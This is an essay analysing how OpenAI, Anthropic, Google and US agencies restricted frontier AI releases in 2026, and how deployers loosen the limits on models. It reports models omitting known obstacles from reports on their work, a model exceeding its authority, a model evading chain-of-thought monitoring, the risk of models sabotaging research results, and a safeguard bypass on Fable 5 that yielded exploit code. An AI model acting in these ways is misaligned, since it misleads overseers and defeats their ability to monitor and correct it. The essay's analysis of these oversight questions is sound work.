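But a fixed standard should also have applied to the next version. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 50 days later. It was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work, according to its system card (the safety report published with the model), quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. This problem is close to one of the two for which OpenAI had withheld GPT-6.1. GPT-6.2 may have been much better than GPT-6.1 and only slightly worse than GPT-6, but outsiders would need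 the scores of all three on the same tests to check this.

A second explanation is that OpenAI changed its approach after an accident. The timing fits, and GPT-6.1's tendency to exceed its authority was the kind of fault that had just caused trouble in training. OpenAI also compared the model with its predecessor, which had been less deceptive about what it had done. GPT-5.6 Sol, released to customers earlier in the year, did very badly in the test based on the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI didn't have that test when it released Sol, so it may simply have learned what to look for. Either way, OpenAI was paying more attention to this kind of behaviour in September than it had before July.

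The remaining possibility is that safety staff had gained influence. A public fight over safety would have embarrassed OpenAI in late September, because Altman had promised on 12 September to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Product staff also had fairly little to lose by withholding GPT-6.1, because they had been selling GPT-6 Astra for less than four weeks and were giving up an update rather than their only flagship model. However, if OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, which it denies, some of the staff with the most reason to object had lost their positions before the decision.

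No public evidence shows that anyone at OpenAI wanted to release GPT-6.1 and had to give way, and without such a disagreement there was nothing to bargain over. The second explanation has the most support, but the first could also be true, because OpenAI could have learned from the accidents and then written stricter tests. Minutes from September would help, particularly if they show whether OpenAI set a passing score before it saw the results.

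### Was GPT-6.1 Terra's rating a routine matter?

OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Terra by 27 October, eight weeks after it first rated a model Critical. Terra is also rated Critical, but Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's example of a job for it is reading invoices and typing the details into accounting software.

In September, Astra's rating had followed weeks of delays, and OpenAI briefed reporters about it. With Terra, by contrast, the company was also advertising half the price of the previous Terra and a quarter of the price per token of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. This suggests that the framework's highest warning had quickly become a normal feature of a product.

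The other reading is that OpenAI had already done the difficult work by building protections for GPT-6 Astra, which it could reuse for Terra. The framework requires sufficient safeguards for every Critical model, but it doesn't require a company to invent new ones or delay each release.

| Critical model | Released in 2026 | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Who can use it | Help with cybersecurity |
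|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | From 3 September | $10 / $50 | Broad release | Advanced work at first only for a small group of testers |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | By 27 October | $1 / $5 | Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu users, and developers | Same protections as GPT-6 Astra |
| GPT-6 Cyber | 5 November | Not stated | A few vetted customers at first | Built for advanced security work |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 17 November | $2 / $10 | Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu users, and developers | Stricter default limits than GPT-6 Astra |
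| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | $8 / $40 | Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu users, and developers | Stricter default limits than GPT-6 Astra |

The GPT-6.2 figures come from Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), which reports the 20% cut used to calculate GPT-6 Astra's price.

Because Terra is cheaper than Astra, the same safeguards may not keep the risk the same. Suppose a criminal has a fixed budget for seeking forbidden help, every attempt uses the same number of tokens, and Terra refuses 91.5% of attempts, as Astra did in OpenAI's tests. If the budget pays for 100 attempts with Astra, about 8 or 9 would succeed. The same budget pays for 1,000 attempts with Terra, and about 85 would succeed.

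In practice, OpenAI would have many chances to notice a customer who made hundreds of such requests. Terra is also weaker than Astra at the hardest coding tasks, so its help might be less useful. But a proper review of Terra should have considered how its price would affect misuse, not only whether the old protections worked on the new model.

OpenAI ran new tests of Terra's behaviour. Help Net Security reports that the model held up well against hidden instructions meant to divert it from its task, and was more likely than the previous Terra to stay within scope and admit its limitations. These results suggest that the company took some care in reusing its safeguards. However, eight weeks of public use is a short time to show that a safeguard works, especially against misuse that is hard to observe.

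OpenAI's actions in November are also evidence that the rating still had meaning. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to only a few customers. Reuters reports that OpenAI's researchers had used it to find 81 serious and previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, and to develop working attacks for 948 flaws in Linux, an operating system that runs on many servers. OpenAI then made its default limits stricter with GPT-6.2.

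The second reading therefore explains the safeguards better. The first is still partly right, because the rating has become much less useful as a warning. "Critical" now covers both a cheap office assistant and a tool built for breaking into software, so customers and regulators can't tell from the rating how dangerous a product is.

### GPT-6.2 Astra and the top of the scale

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, together with the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol. In a test using recent flaws in Google's Chrome browser, GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its own choosing on the target in 53.5% of attempts, up from 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. But thezvi notes that the security firm Irregular's results show no improvement over GPT-6 Astra, and Infobae reports that the 15 hardest challenges remained unsolved.

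Both Astra models are rated Critical, the highest level in OpenAI's framework. thezvi suggests there should perhaps be a further level. Otherwise, a model could become far better at cyberattacks without triggering another requirement in the framework. OpenAI would have to decide what "sufficiently minimize" means at each new model's level of capability, and the easiest comparison would be with the previous model. According to the incremental view, this is when a standard is likely to drift.

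So far, OpenAI has used its discretion to become stricter. GPT-6.2 Astra refuses more high-risk requests by default than GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI admits that this makes it less useful even for permitted security work. At launch, OpenAI planned to offer a version that refuses fewer security requests, but only to a small group of customers it had approved separately.

OpenAI had commercial reasons to be more lenient. Bloomberg describes it as competing intensely with Anthropic for business customers, with Anthropic's stock market listing days away and OpenAI raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. But the stricter limits fell mainly on security researchers, so few of OpenAI's customers had a reason to complain. Customers who want spreadsheets and financial models, the main selling points Bloomberg lists, lost very little and got a lower price.

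The release was less strict in other respects. OpenAI found that both GPT-6.2 models were easier to talk out of their safeguards than GPT-6 Astra, and it adjusted when they refuse. It also found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests, just as GPT-6 Astra had been better than GPT-5.6 Sol. thezvi expects this kind of monitoring to soon have little value in the cases that matter most, though he accepts that monitors can still catch particular sabotage attempts when they have access to the model's actions as well as its reasoning.

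NASA's engineers also measured and reported the erosion of the O-rings, and NASA kept flying the shuttle. OpenAI has twice reported that a safeguard had become less reliable and then released the model. Two releases are too few to establish a pattern, and OpenAI has added other protections, whereas NASA flew with the same joint. It would look much more like normalised deviance if OpenAI kept releasing models whose reasoning was harder to monitor each time and cited the earlier releases as evidence that this was acceptable.

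GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model OpenAI released to the public after rating it High in AI self-improvement, the threshold for models that help researchers as much as a very good mid-career engineer would. OpenAI's system card describes one risk, that a model might alter test results or introduce flaws into research software, and that the damage could pass review and affect later models. Before letting staff use the model more widely for coding, OpenAI examined its behaviour, improved the isolation of its research systems and built a central system for monitoring and stopping models' work. This followed the framework, under which a rating leads to safeguards. thezvi praises OpenAI for admitting that the model had crossed the threshold but doubts that the safeguards would be enough when it mattered most.

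### What explains the stricter rules

Vaughan set out to explain how standards loosen, and researchers have mostly used the idea of a coalition to explain why organisations compromise on their goals. OpenAI mostly did the opposite from July to November, so those months are a harder test of both explanations.

OpenAI's controls developed in a way that fits Lindblom's version of the incremental view, which holds that small steps are safer because people can correct their mistakes fairly quickly. OpenAI strengthened the isolation of its research systems after the July break-in, and removed live internet access from frontier training after the September incident. According to IT之家's summary of the account OpenAI published on 18 November, the Hugging Face incident showed that isolation alone can't contain highly capable models, and OpenAI can now stop a research model's further output within 35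 seconds of an order to do so.

Learning this way was harmful, since the lesson in July came from an attack on another company. Lindblom's argument depends on mistakes being small enough to correct, and the first mistake with a more capable model might be too large. OpenAI seems to recognise this. On the day it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document their safety reasoning before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", so they were not yet a firm requirement. By November it said that its safety-case process slows releases but makes it more confident in them.

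If the accidents caused the tightening, as the incremental view holds, the new controls should gradually loosen once several months pass without another accident, though nobody can test this yet. Monitoring is an obvious candidate for loosening because it requires about 20% more computing and produces false alarms that annoy customers. A developer under pressure could first exempt the runs that seem least risky, as OpenAI did before July.

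Each pause followed new evidence of danger, so the bargaining view isn't needed to explain the pauses. It is more useful for explaining the agreements with outside evaluators that OpenAI signed on 16 November, the day California sued, because these didn't follow any new finding about a model. ITPro sees them as a response to political pressure.

thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, argues that the agreements fall short of what Altman pledged in September, which was to give evaluators the same access as employees. They provide some of the internal resources that researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needs. He welcomes them anyway, because in his view nobody was forcing OpenAI to sign and the evaluators are credible.

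The terms agreed with Apollo Research, one of the four evaluators, appear to be a compromise between the two organisations' interests. A team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it can't ask for removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can tell readers if OpenAI refuses to confirm something. One claim Apollo will examine is that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind a model's attempt to subvert its safeguards. Both Astra releases had made that claim more doubtful.

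## How governments entered the release of Claude Mythos, Claude Fable and GPT-5.6

As far as outsiders can tell, OpenAI decided for itself how to restrict its Astra models. A few months earlier, the US government had been directly involved in two other releases. In June 2026 it cut off foreign access to Anthropic's newest models three days after their launch, and two weeks later OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Neither company's safety framework required these limits. They followed an earlier restriction in April, which no government is known to have requested.

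### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not offer it to the public. It gave members of a new programme, Project Glasswing, access to the model for cybersecurity work only. Anthropic named eleven outside launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

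The model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic expected such capabilities to soon reach people less committed to using them safely, and wanted to give defenders a head start. The game-theory calculation in *The Oracle's Gambit* later supported the same policy for this model.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview states that the restriction "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". The card's summary of the risks assessed under that policy covers chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research, but not cyberattacks. Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risk remained low in all these areas, so the restriction went further than the policy required.

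The drawback was the lack of a written rule for when Anthropic could lift the restriction. On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that a general release would need safeguards that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built yet. One week later, it released Fable 5, a public model of the same class. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out how quickly the company moved from considering no existing safeguard sufficient to offering a public version.

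In the month before the launch, Anthropic had doubled the number of people working on these safeguards, so the safeguards may have been nearly ready on 2 June. But Anthropic had not published a standard that they had to meet, so outsiders cannot check whether they met it that week.

### Was the risk discussion late?

The Responsible Scaling Policy did require Anthropic to publish something about Mythos Preview. A forum post, *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, argues that the company did so too late. Version 3.0 of the policy contained two relevant duties:

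- When Anthropic publicly deployed a model significantly more capable than those in its latest Risk Report, it had to publish a discussion of how the model changed the report's analysis.
- It had to publish the same kind of discussion within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models.

Anthropic made an early version available for internal use on 24 February, after a 24-hour alignment review, the first it had held before an internal release. It published the discussion 42 days later, on 7 April. Anthropic describes the risk discussed there as the possibility that a model with wide access inside an organisation might tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions, for example by altering the results of safety research.

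The 30 days start only when Anthropic determines that a model is in scope, and the policy set no deadline for that. Anthropic rated the risk from misaligned models as "very low, but higher than for previous models". The post does not settle whether this counts as a significant additional risk, and readers can reasonably disagree.

The post makes a stronger case about the first duty. By 7 April, many of the partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks. Anthropic cites the duty for released models in its system card to explain its risk discussion, which suggests that the company considered Glasswing a public deployment. The post argues that, if so, the launch partners' earlier access should also have counted as one, because their software reaches almost the whole internet.

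A commenter from outside Anthropic replied that "public deployment" naturally means ordinary people can use the model, and they couldn't. On this reading, someone probably wrote the system card passage without much thought, perhaps when the company still planned a general release. Another commenter, tired of this kind of defence, said Anthropic should stop making ambiguous commitments if it didn't want to be held to them. Anthropic does not seem to have answered the complaint publicly.

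If Anthropic weakened a commitment here, it did so by interpretation, since "publicly deploy" and "determine" can each be read in a way that delays the duty without any change to the text. Version 3.1, published on 2 April, changed the wording of the second duty, but by then 30 days had already passed since internal use began. A badly drafted clause and a missed deadline fit the incremental view fairly well. Anthropic may also have had a motive for waiting, because an earlier discussion would have revealed an unannounced model.

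### The executive order of 2 June

American officials began working on a response soon after the Mythos announcement. By the end of June, Anthropic had spent ten weeks consulting with the government while officials developed an executive order on advanced AI.

President Trump was due to sign a broader version of the executive order on 21 May but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects". *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) says Trump had reportedly heard from David Sacks, his former adviser on AI, and from technology executives. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* mentions concerns that the earlier version could make the United States less competitive. Trump signed a narrower order on 2 June.

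The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to set up a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities and setting the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify. By the same date, agencies also had to set up a voluntary framework under which developers could ask whether a model was covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who would get it early.

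The executive order puts the 30 days before the release to trusted partners, though news reports often described them as a review before public release. The public may therefore wait longer, as Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* explains. For example, if the government took all 30 days and the partners then had the model to themselves for two weeks, the public would get it after 44 days.

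The order says it doesn't authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models. Senator Bernie Sanders, quoted by King & Spalding, said it "does almost nothing to protect Americans" because it was voluntary. But the order left the agencies' existing legal powers intact, and the government used one of them ten days later.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released its next model on 9 June in what it calls two configurations. It released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted partners.

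At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a government directive to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. American export law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the country as an export. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the order, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

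The US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to exclude foreigners from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the government hadn't ordered a general shutdown. But the order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it had little choice but to disable both models for everyone, including Americans.

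In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The cause was a report by researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner. They had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

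Anthropic then ran the same tasks on other models. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested, even Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration. On this evidence, the bypass gave attackers almost nothing new. Anthropic argued that government recalls over such findings would essentially halt all new frontier releases.

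This argument is strong about the reported result, though the tests are Anthropic's own. It is weaker about the method, because officials may have worried that a trick that got past the safeguards once could be extended to more dangerous tasks. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* also mentions a reported fear, based on anonymous sources, that a China-linked group might use the bypass to reach Mythos's capabilities.

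The order was surprising because American officials had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, relaying reporting by The Information, says they raised no objection when Anthropic announced the release. The article names Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon as another likely factor in what followed.

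### What Anthropic gave to get the models back

The government restored access in stages. On 26 June it let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for its other Glasswing partners, including foreign ones.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. It blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Fable 5's classifiers already had a large "safety margin", meaning they deliberately blocked many requests that were probably harmless. Anthropic thought the Amazon bypass had reached only into this margin, and the new classifier widened it further.

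A wider margin mostly affects people who mean no harm. Suppose, for illustration, that one request in 10,000 is dangerous and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the others. It would then block about 100 harmless requests for every dangerous one. Anthropic acknowledged that its change would interrupt more routine coding and debugging.

It also promised the government much more than a repair:

- earlier access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards
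- quick reports of serious bypasses and misuse
- dedicated staff and a significant amount of computing power for joint testing and research
- help in developing a voluntary standard for the whole industry

In a letter seen by Reuters and reported by DW, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick tied the lifting of the controls to commitments by Anthropic. Some of these built on earlier cooperation, but promising staff and computing power for the government's priorities goes well beyond fixing one bypass and looks like part of a settlement.

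The episode also showed that there was no agreed way to decide how severe a bypass must be before a government should act. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners have started drafting a severity scale. It would score a bypass on how much it adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. The Amazon bypass would presumably score very low on the first measure. But governments can't use the scale to decide what to do until someone attaches a response to each score, and they have not agreed to use it.

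### GPT-5.6 and what "voluntary" meant

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that the company limited the first release to a small group of partners at the government's request, and had told the government who they were. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* puts the number of partners at around 20. OpenAI opened the models to the public on 9 July.

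OpenAI's own framework didn't require this. Sol, the most capable version, had not crossed the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, it found flaws and some building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete, working attack by itself. Four months later, GPT-6.1 Terra, which OpenAI did rate Critical, had a less restricted launch than GPT-5.6.

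OpenAI did give a safety reason for releasing GPT-5.6 in phases. It said that its tests couldn't capture every way people might use the model or combine it with other tools, and that the model was a big step up in capability. This could explain a cautious start, but it doesn't explain why the government needed to know who the customers were.

It is less clear who chose the customers. OpenAI wrote only that it had shared their participation with the government, whereas the Associated Press (2026) reported that the administration had approved them. Altman had reportedly told staff to expect approval customer by customer. According to a Reuters report in TechCentral, he also objected publicly to the government "picking the customers", although he thought extensive safety testing was a reasonable idea. These accounts suggest that OpenAI proposed the customers and the government could refuse them.

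The word "voluntary" was accurate in the sense that no known order compelled OpenAI, and the framework that the executive order called for wasn't finished. But OpenAI had just seen the government order a rival's main product off the market with immediate effect. Refusing would have risked the same treatment, or at least a long dispute with officials whose goodwill it needed, while agreeing delayed it by less than two weeks.

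OpenAI similarly described its consent as the strongest path to a broad release in the coming weeks, but said this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advised developers to consider allowing for the 30-day review in their release timelines. If developers do this, the review can become routine without being compulsory.

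### Which agencies took part

Several parts of the government were involved, and their formal roles did not match their influence. Commerce had only a consulting role in the order's framework for new models, but it could impose export controls.

| Body | Role in the order's review framework | Known part in the June cases |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | Helps lead; its director decides which models are covered | None reported by name |
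| Treasury | Helps lead | Consulted with Anthropic on the approach |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency | Helps lead, for Homeland Security | None reported by name |
| Office of the National Cyber Director | Consulted | Held the talks that led to GPT-5.6's phased release |
| Office of Science and Technology Policy | Consulted, through the president's science adviser | Took part in the same push |
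| Commerce | Consulted, through its standards institute | Imposed and lifted the export controls; tested Fable 5's safeguards |

The Decoder reports that OpenAI had already told senior officials about its plans for a limited release when Commerce Secretary Lutnick called Altman and warned him not to go ahead without sign-off from more agencies. OpenAI had apparently satisfied the White House offices it was dealing with, but not Lutnick.

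This doesn't prove that the agencies disagreed about how dangerous GPT-5.6 was. Lutnick may have wanted to check the model more carefully, give his department a bigger role, or avoid another emergency like the one over Fable 5. OpenAI couldn't be sure whose agreement it needed, which in Allison's terms is an uncertain action channel.

Commerce's position on Fable 5 is also hard to follow. One part of the department had imposed the controls. Researchers at another part, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. They may not have reached this view until after 12 June. If they held it by then, the department either didn't ask them or decided that their answer wasn't enough.

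### Google's Gemini 4 Argon

By September, several companies were giving selected partners first access to their most capable cyber tools. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to everyone on 1 September but limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in areas such as cybersecurity and life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

On 30 September Google withheld its new flagship model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public, as AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported. Members of Google's Fairwind Program, which serves governments and trusted partners, got the model first. Free Press Journal's *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders* adds that trusted defenders and Google's own teams would have it without the cyber safeguards. Google was taking part in the government's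 voluntary process and using early users' feedback to improve its safeguards. It gave no date for a general release.

The restriction lasted about two weeks. In October Google opened Argon to developers and to paying subscribers of its AI Pro and Ultra plans, according to Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Argon is now available in the Gemini app*. The News International's *Google’s flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon is here* reports that Google also planned to admit hundreds of new partners to Fairwind and give them a version of Argon with special cybersecurity capabilities.

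Google had reasons to hurry, since it hadn't released a new flagship since November 2025 and had dropped Gemini 3.5 Pro. The short delay may mean that early users found few problems, or that Google had planned a brief first phase. Google didn't say what result would have made it wait longer. It also isn't public whether the government asked for the restriction, as it had with GPT-5.6, or only received early access.

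| Model | First users | Who set the limit | When the public got access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Over 50 organisations | Anthropic | Never; Fable 5, a public model of the same class, came after 63 days |
| Fable 5 | Everyone | Commerce for foreigners; Anthropic extended it to all users | Restored 19 days after the suspension |
| GPT-5.6 | Around 20 organisations | OpenAI, at the government's request | After 13 days |
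| Gemini 4 Argon | Fairwind members | Google, while taking part in the voluntary process | After about two weeks, for developers and paying subscribers |

### Marketing or a shortage of chips?

Sceptics suspect that safety wasn't the main reason for these restrictions. A model that sounds too dangerous to release attracts a lot of attention, as OpenAI found with GPT-2. A company that lacks the computing capacity to serve everyone can also present a limited release as caution.

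The marketing explanation has some circumstantial support. Anthropic heavily stressed the dangers of Mythos Preview in April. On 2 June, it announced a large expansion of Glasswing, one day after sharing its plans to become a public company, 9to5Mac (2026) reports. But The Decoder notes that independent groups and companies confirmed some of the risks. The danger could also be real even if the publicity helped Anthropic. Marketing explains the restrictions only if Anthropic would have released the model widely had restricting it brought no publicity, and there is no evidence that it would have.

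Limited computing capacity is harder to rule out as a reason for restricting access. When Fable 5 returned in July, subscribers could use it for up to half of their weekly limits, and after a week they had to pay for it with usage credits. Anthropic didn't say why, but a shortage of chips would be one reason to ration a popular model. OpenAI said it was limiting access to an especially fast version of GPT-5.6 Sol while it expanded capacity.

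A shortage of chips could explain part of the Mythos Preview restriction, but not why the US government wanted to know who OpenAI's customers were or why it excluded foreigners from Fable 5. Testing this explanation would require knowing how much computing capacity Anthropic had in April, and whether it widened access when new chips arrived or when new safeguards were ready. For Fable 5, the timing more plausibly depended on safeguards, because Anthropic moved staff from other teams to build them before the launch.

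### Who bore the costs

The order most obviously harmed foreign users, whom the government had singled out. It applied to a German hospital's security team but not to an American criminal, although the Amazon bypass would have worked equally well for both. Nationality is a poor measure of who will misuse a model. But export controls distinguish between Americans and foreigners, so the decision to use them largely determined who lost access.

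American users lost the models too, because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from foreign users. Foreign members of Glasswing had to wait longer. On 30 June, four days after some American organisations regained Mythos 5, Anthropic said only that it was still coordinating with the government about the rest. These partners were using the model to find flaws in their own software, which people in many countries may depend on.

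Smaller organisations were at a disadvantage from the start. By early June, Glasswing had grown to roughly 200 members after Anthropic invited about 150 new ones, but Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Most of them had no early access, and some may have learned of a flaw only when a better-equipped company published a patch.

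A completely open release would also have harmed anyone whose software an attacker broke into with the model's help. These people had no more say in these decisions than the excluded users did. The bargaining view predicts that settlements will harm people who took no part in them, but almost any decision here would have done so.

### A template or a settlement?

On the incremental reading, the government adopted one company's improvised solution as its template. In April Anthropic limited access to selected trusted organisations because it lacked safeguards good enough for a public release. In June the executive order planned a "trusted partners" phase for all covered models, preceded by a government review. OpenAI's preview used a similar arrangement before the official framework existed, and Google did something similar in September. Each step was a modest change from the one before, and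 nobody seems to have proposed in April that officials should help choose the first customers for every leading model.

Anthropic's ten weeks of consultation make it plausible that officials borrowed the idea. But giving defenders early access is a sensible policy for a model that is good at finding software flaws, so Google might have done it without the earlier cases.

The suspension of Fable 5 doesn't fit the incremental reading, because it was abrupt, used a different legal power and applied to a model already on sale. The postponed May version of the order also fits poorly, because people knew they were arguing about how far the government should go, and the president changed his mind after some of them objected.

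The bargaining view explains both better. Executives who could reach the president got a weaker order. Anthropic, which was losing business every day, promised staff, computing power and early access to get its models back. OpenAI then accepted a short delay rather than risk a long one. These commitments became stricter largely because the companies' alternatives to a deal had got worse, as the bargaining view predicts.

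However, the bargaining explanation doesn't fit the restriction on Mythos Preview well, since no outside party is known to have demanded it and Anthropic's own policy didn't require it. It also doesn't fit the timing of the June order well. Neither Anthropic nor the government visibly gained or lost power between 9 and 12 June, but officials did learn of the Amazon report. They may have overreacted to it, but they were reacting to evidence about a safeguard. Bargaining doesn't explain Google's restriction either, unless Google gave way to an unreported demand or expected one after seeing what had happened to Anthropic.

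The rule account explains these restrictions least well, because no published threshold required any of them. The government's threshold is part of a classified process, so outsiders won't be able to check whether a later restriction follows from it.

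## Companies and agencies that deploy the models

The US government was also an Anthropic customer, and in that role it had been arguing with the company since 2025 over limits on its models. The incremental and bargaining views both came from research on ordinary companies and government offices, so they should apply to deployers at least as well as to developers.

### What a deployer can limit

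A deployer's choices matter most with AI agents, which are models connected to tools to carry out tasks with little supervision. For example, a company that buys an agent to handle its suppliers' invoices can limit who uses it, which tools and data it can reach, how long it works on its own, and which actions need a person's approval. This hypothetical table shows how much those limits could change in a year.

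| Limit | At first | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Six people in accounts | Everyone in finance |
| Tools | Reads invoices and drafts payments | Also sends payments and emails suppliers |
| Data | One mailbox | The finance department's shared files |
| Autonomy | One invoice at a time, on request | Works through the queue overnight |
| Human approval | Every payment | Payments above $1,000 |

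On the incremental view, permissions grow through exceptions and changes to settings, usually after a period in which nothing went wrong. The company updates its written policy later.

An uneventful period can be weak evidence. If the agent gets a share $p$ of payments wrong, the chance that staff check 200 payments and find no mistake is

$$(1-p)^{200}$$

An AI agent that gets 1.5% of payments wrong still has about a 5% chance of getting 200 in a row right. Staff who stop checking after 200 correct payments therefore can't rule out that error rate, which would mean about 75 wrong payments a month if the agent makes 5,000. If none of the 200 payments involved a fraudulent invoice, these checks also don't show how the agent handles one.

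The bargaining view is more useful for limits the developer imposes, because a deployer needs the developer's agreement to remove them. It predicts that deployers will negotiate these limits away in contracts, and that the customers the developer most needs to keep will get the most removed. It also predicts that limits protecting outsiders will be removed first, since a deployer has its own reasons to keep the limits that protect the deployer.

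### Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India

Microsoft was an early deployer of OpenAI's models. In its response to the UK AI Safety Summit, Microsoft (2023) described a joint Deployment Safety Board with OpenAI, with processes dating from 2021. If a model reached agreed capability thresholds, the board was to review it before its first release or "downstream deployment". Microsoft wrote that GPT-4 had gone through this process.

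At least one early use of GPT-4 apparently went ahead without the board's review. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times in a story published in June 2024 that Microsoft had tested the model in its Bing search engine in India in late 2022 without the board's approval. He also said the board did nothing to stop the wider launch. A Microsoft spokesman first denied that the tests had used any OpenAI model. He later said that small tests had included an early version of what became GPT-4, and that the board hadn't reviewed them beforehand.

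The New Yorker's 2026 investigation of OpenAI found that the company had advised against the test and that the users didn't know which model they were talking to, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*.

The test's effect on those users is less clear. Futurism reports that by late November 2022, people were complaining on Microsoft's forum about the chatbot's behaviour. But Business Today's *Microsoft's Bing AI chatbot 'Sydney' was secretly tested in India for years* (2023) suggests that some of the complaints could be about an older model. Microsoft could have cleared this up at the time, but Semafor's *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot Sydney* points out that the company didn't at first disclose the Indian test or what it had learned there.

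Microsoft launched the new Bing more widely in February 2023. OpenAI had warned Microsoft not to rush, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Business Today's *OpenAI warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing* (2023). The chatbot soon insulted users and lied to them. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* reports that Microsoft then limited conversations to five turns because the problems mostly appeared in long ones.

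The incremental view could explain the missing review. If Microsoft had been testing chatbots in India for years, its staff may have seen one more small test as routine rather than as the "first release" that needed the board's approval. That interpretation would have weakened the commitment, but no public record shows what the staff thought.

The bargaining view explains why the board made so little difference. Microsoft was OpenAI's main investor and supplied its computing power, so OpenAI had few ways to punish it for going ahead. But there is no sign that the companies negotiated over the test or that OpenAI got anything in return, so Microsoft seems to have just skipped a step that nobody could enforce.

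### The Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses"

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is much better documented because it went to court. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes the negotiations using both sides' emails and draft contracts.

The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had used a special version of Claude since March 2025. Anthropic's usage policy for this version was already looser than the commercial one. It allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were purely contractual. Anthropic couldn't see what the Pentagon asked the model, and couldn't change it or switch it off while the Pentagon was running it.

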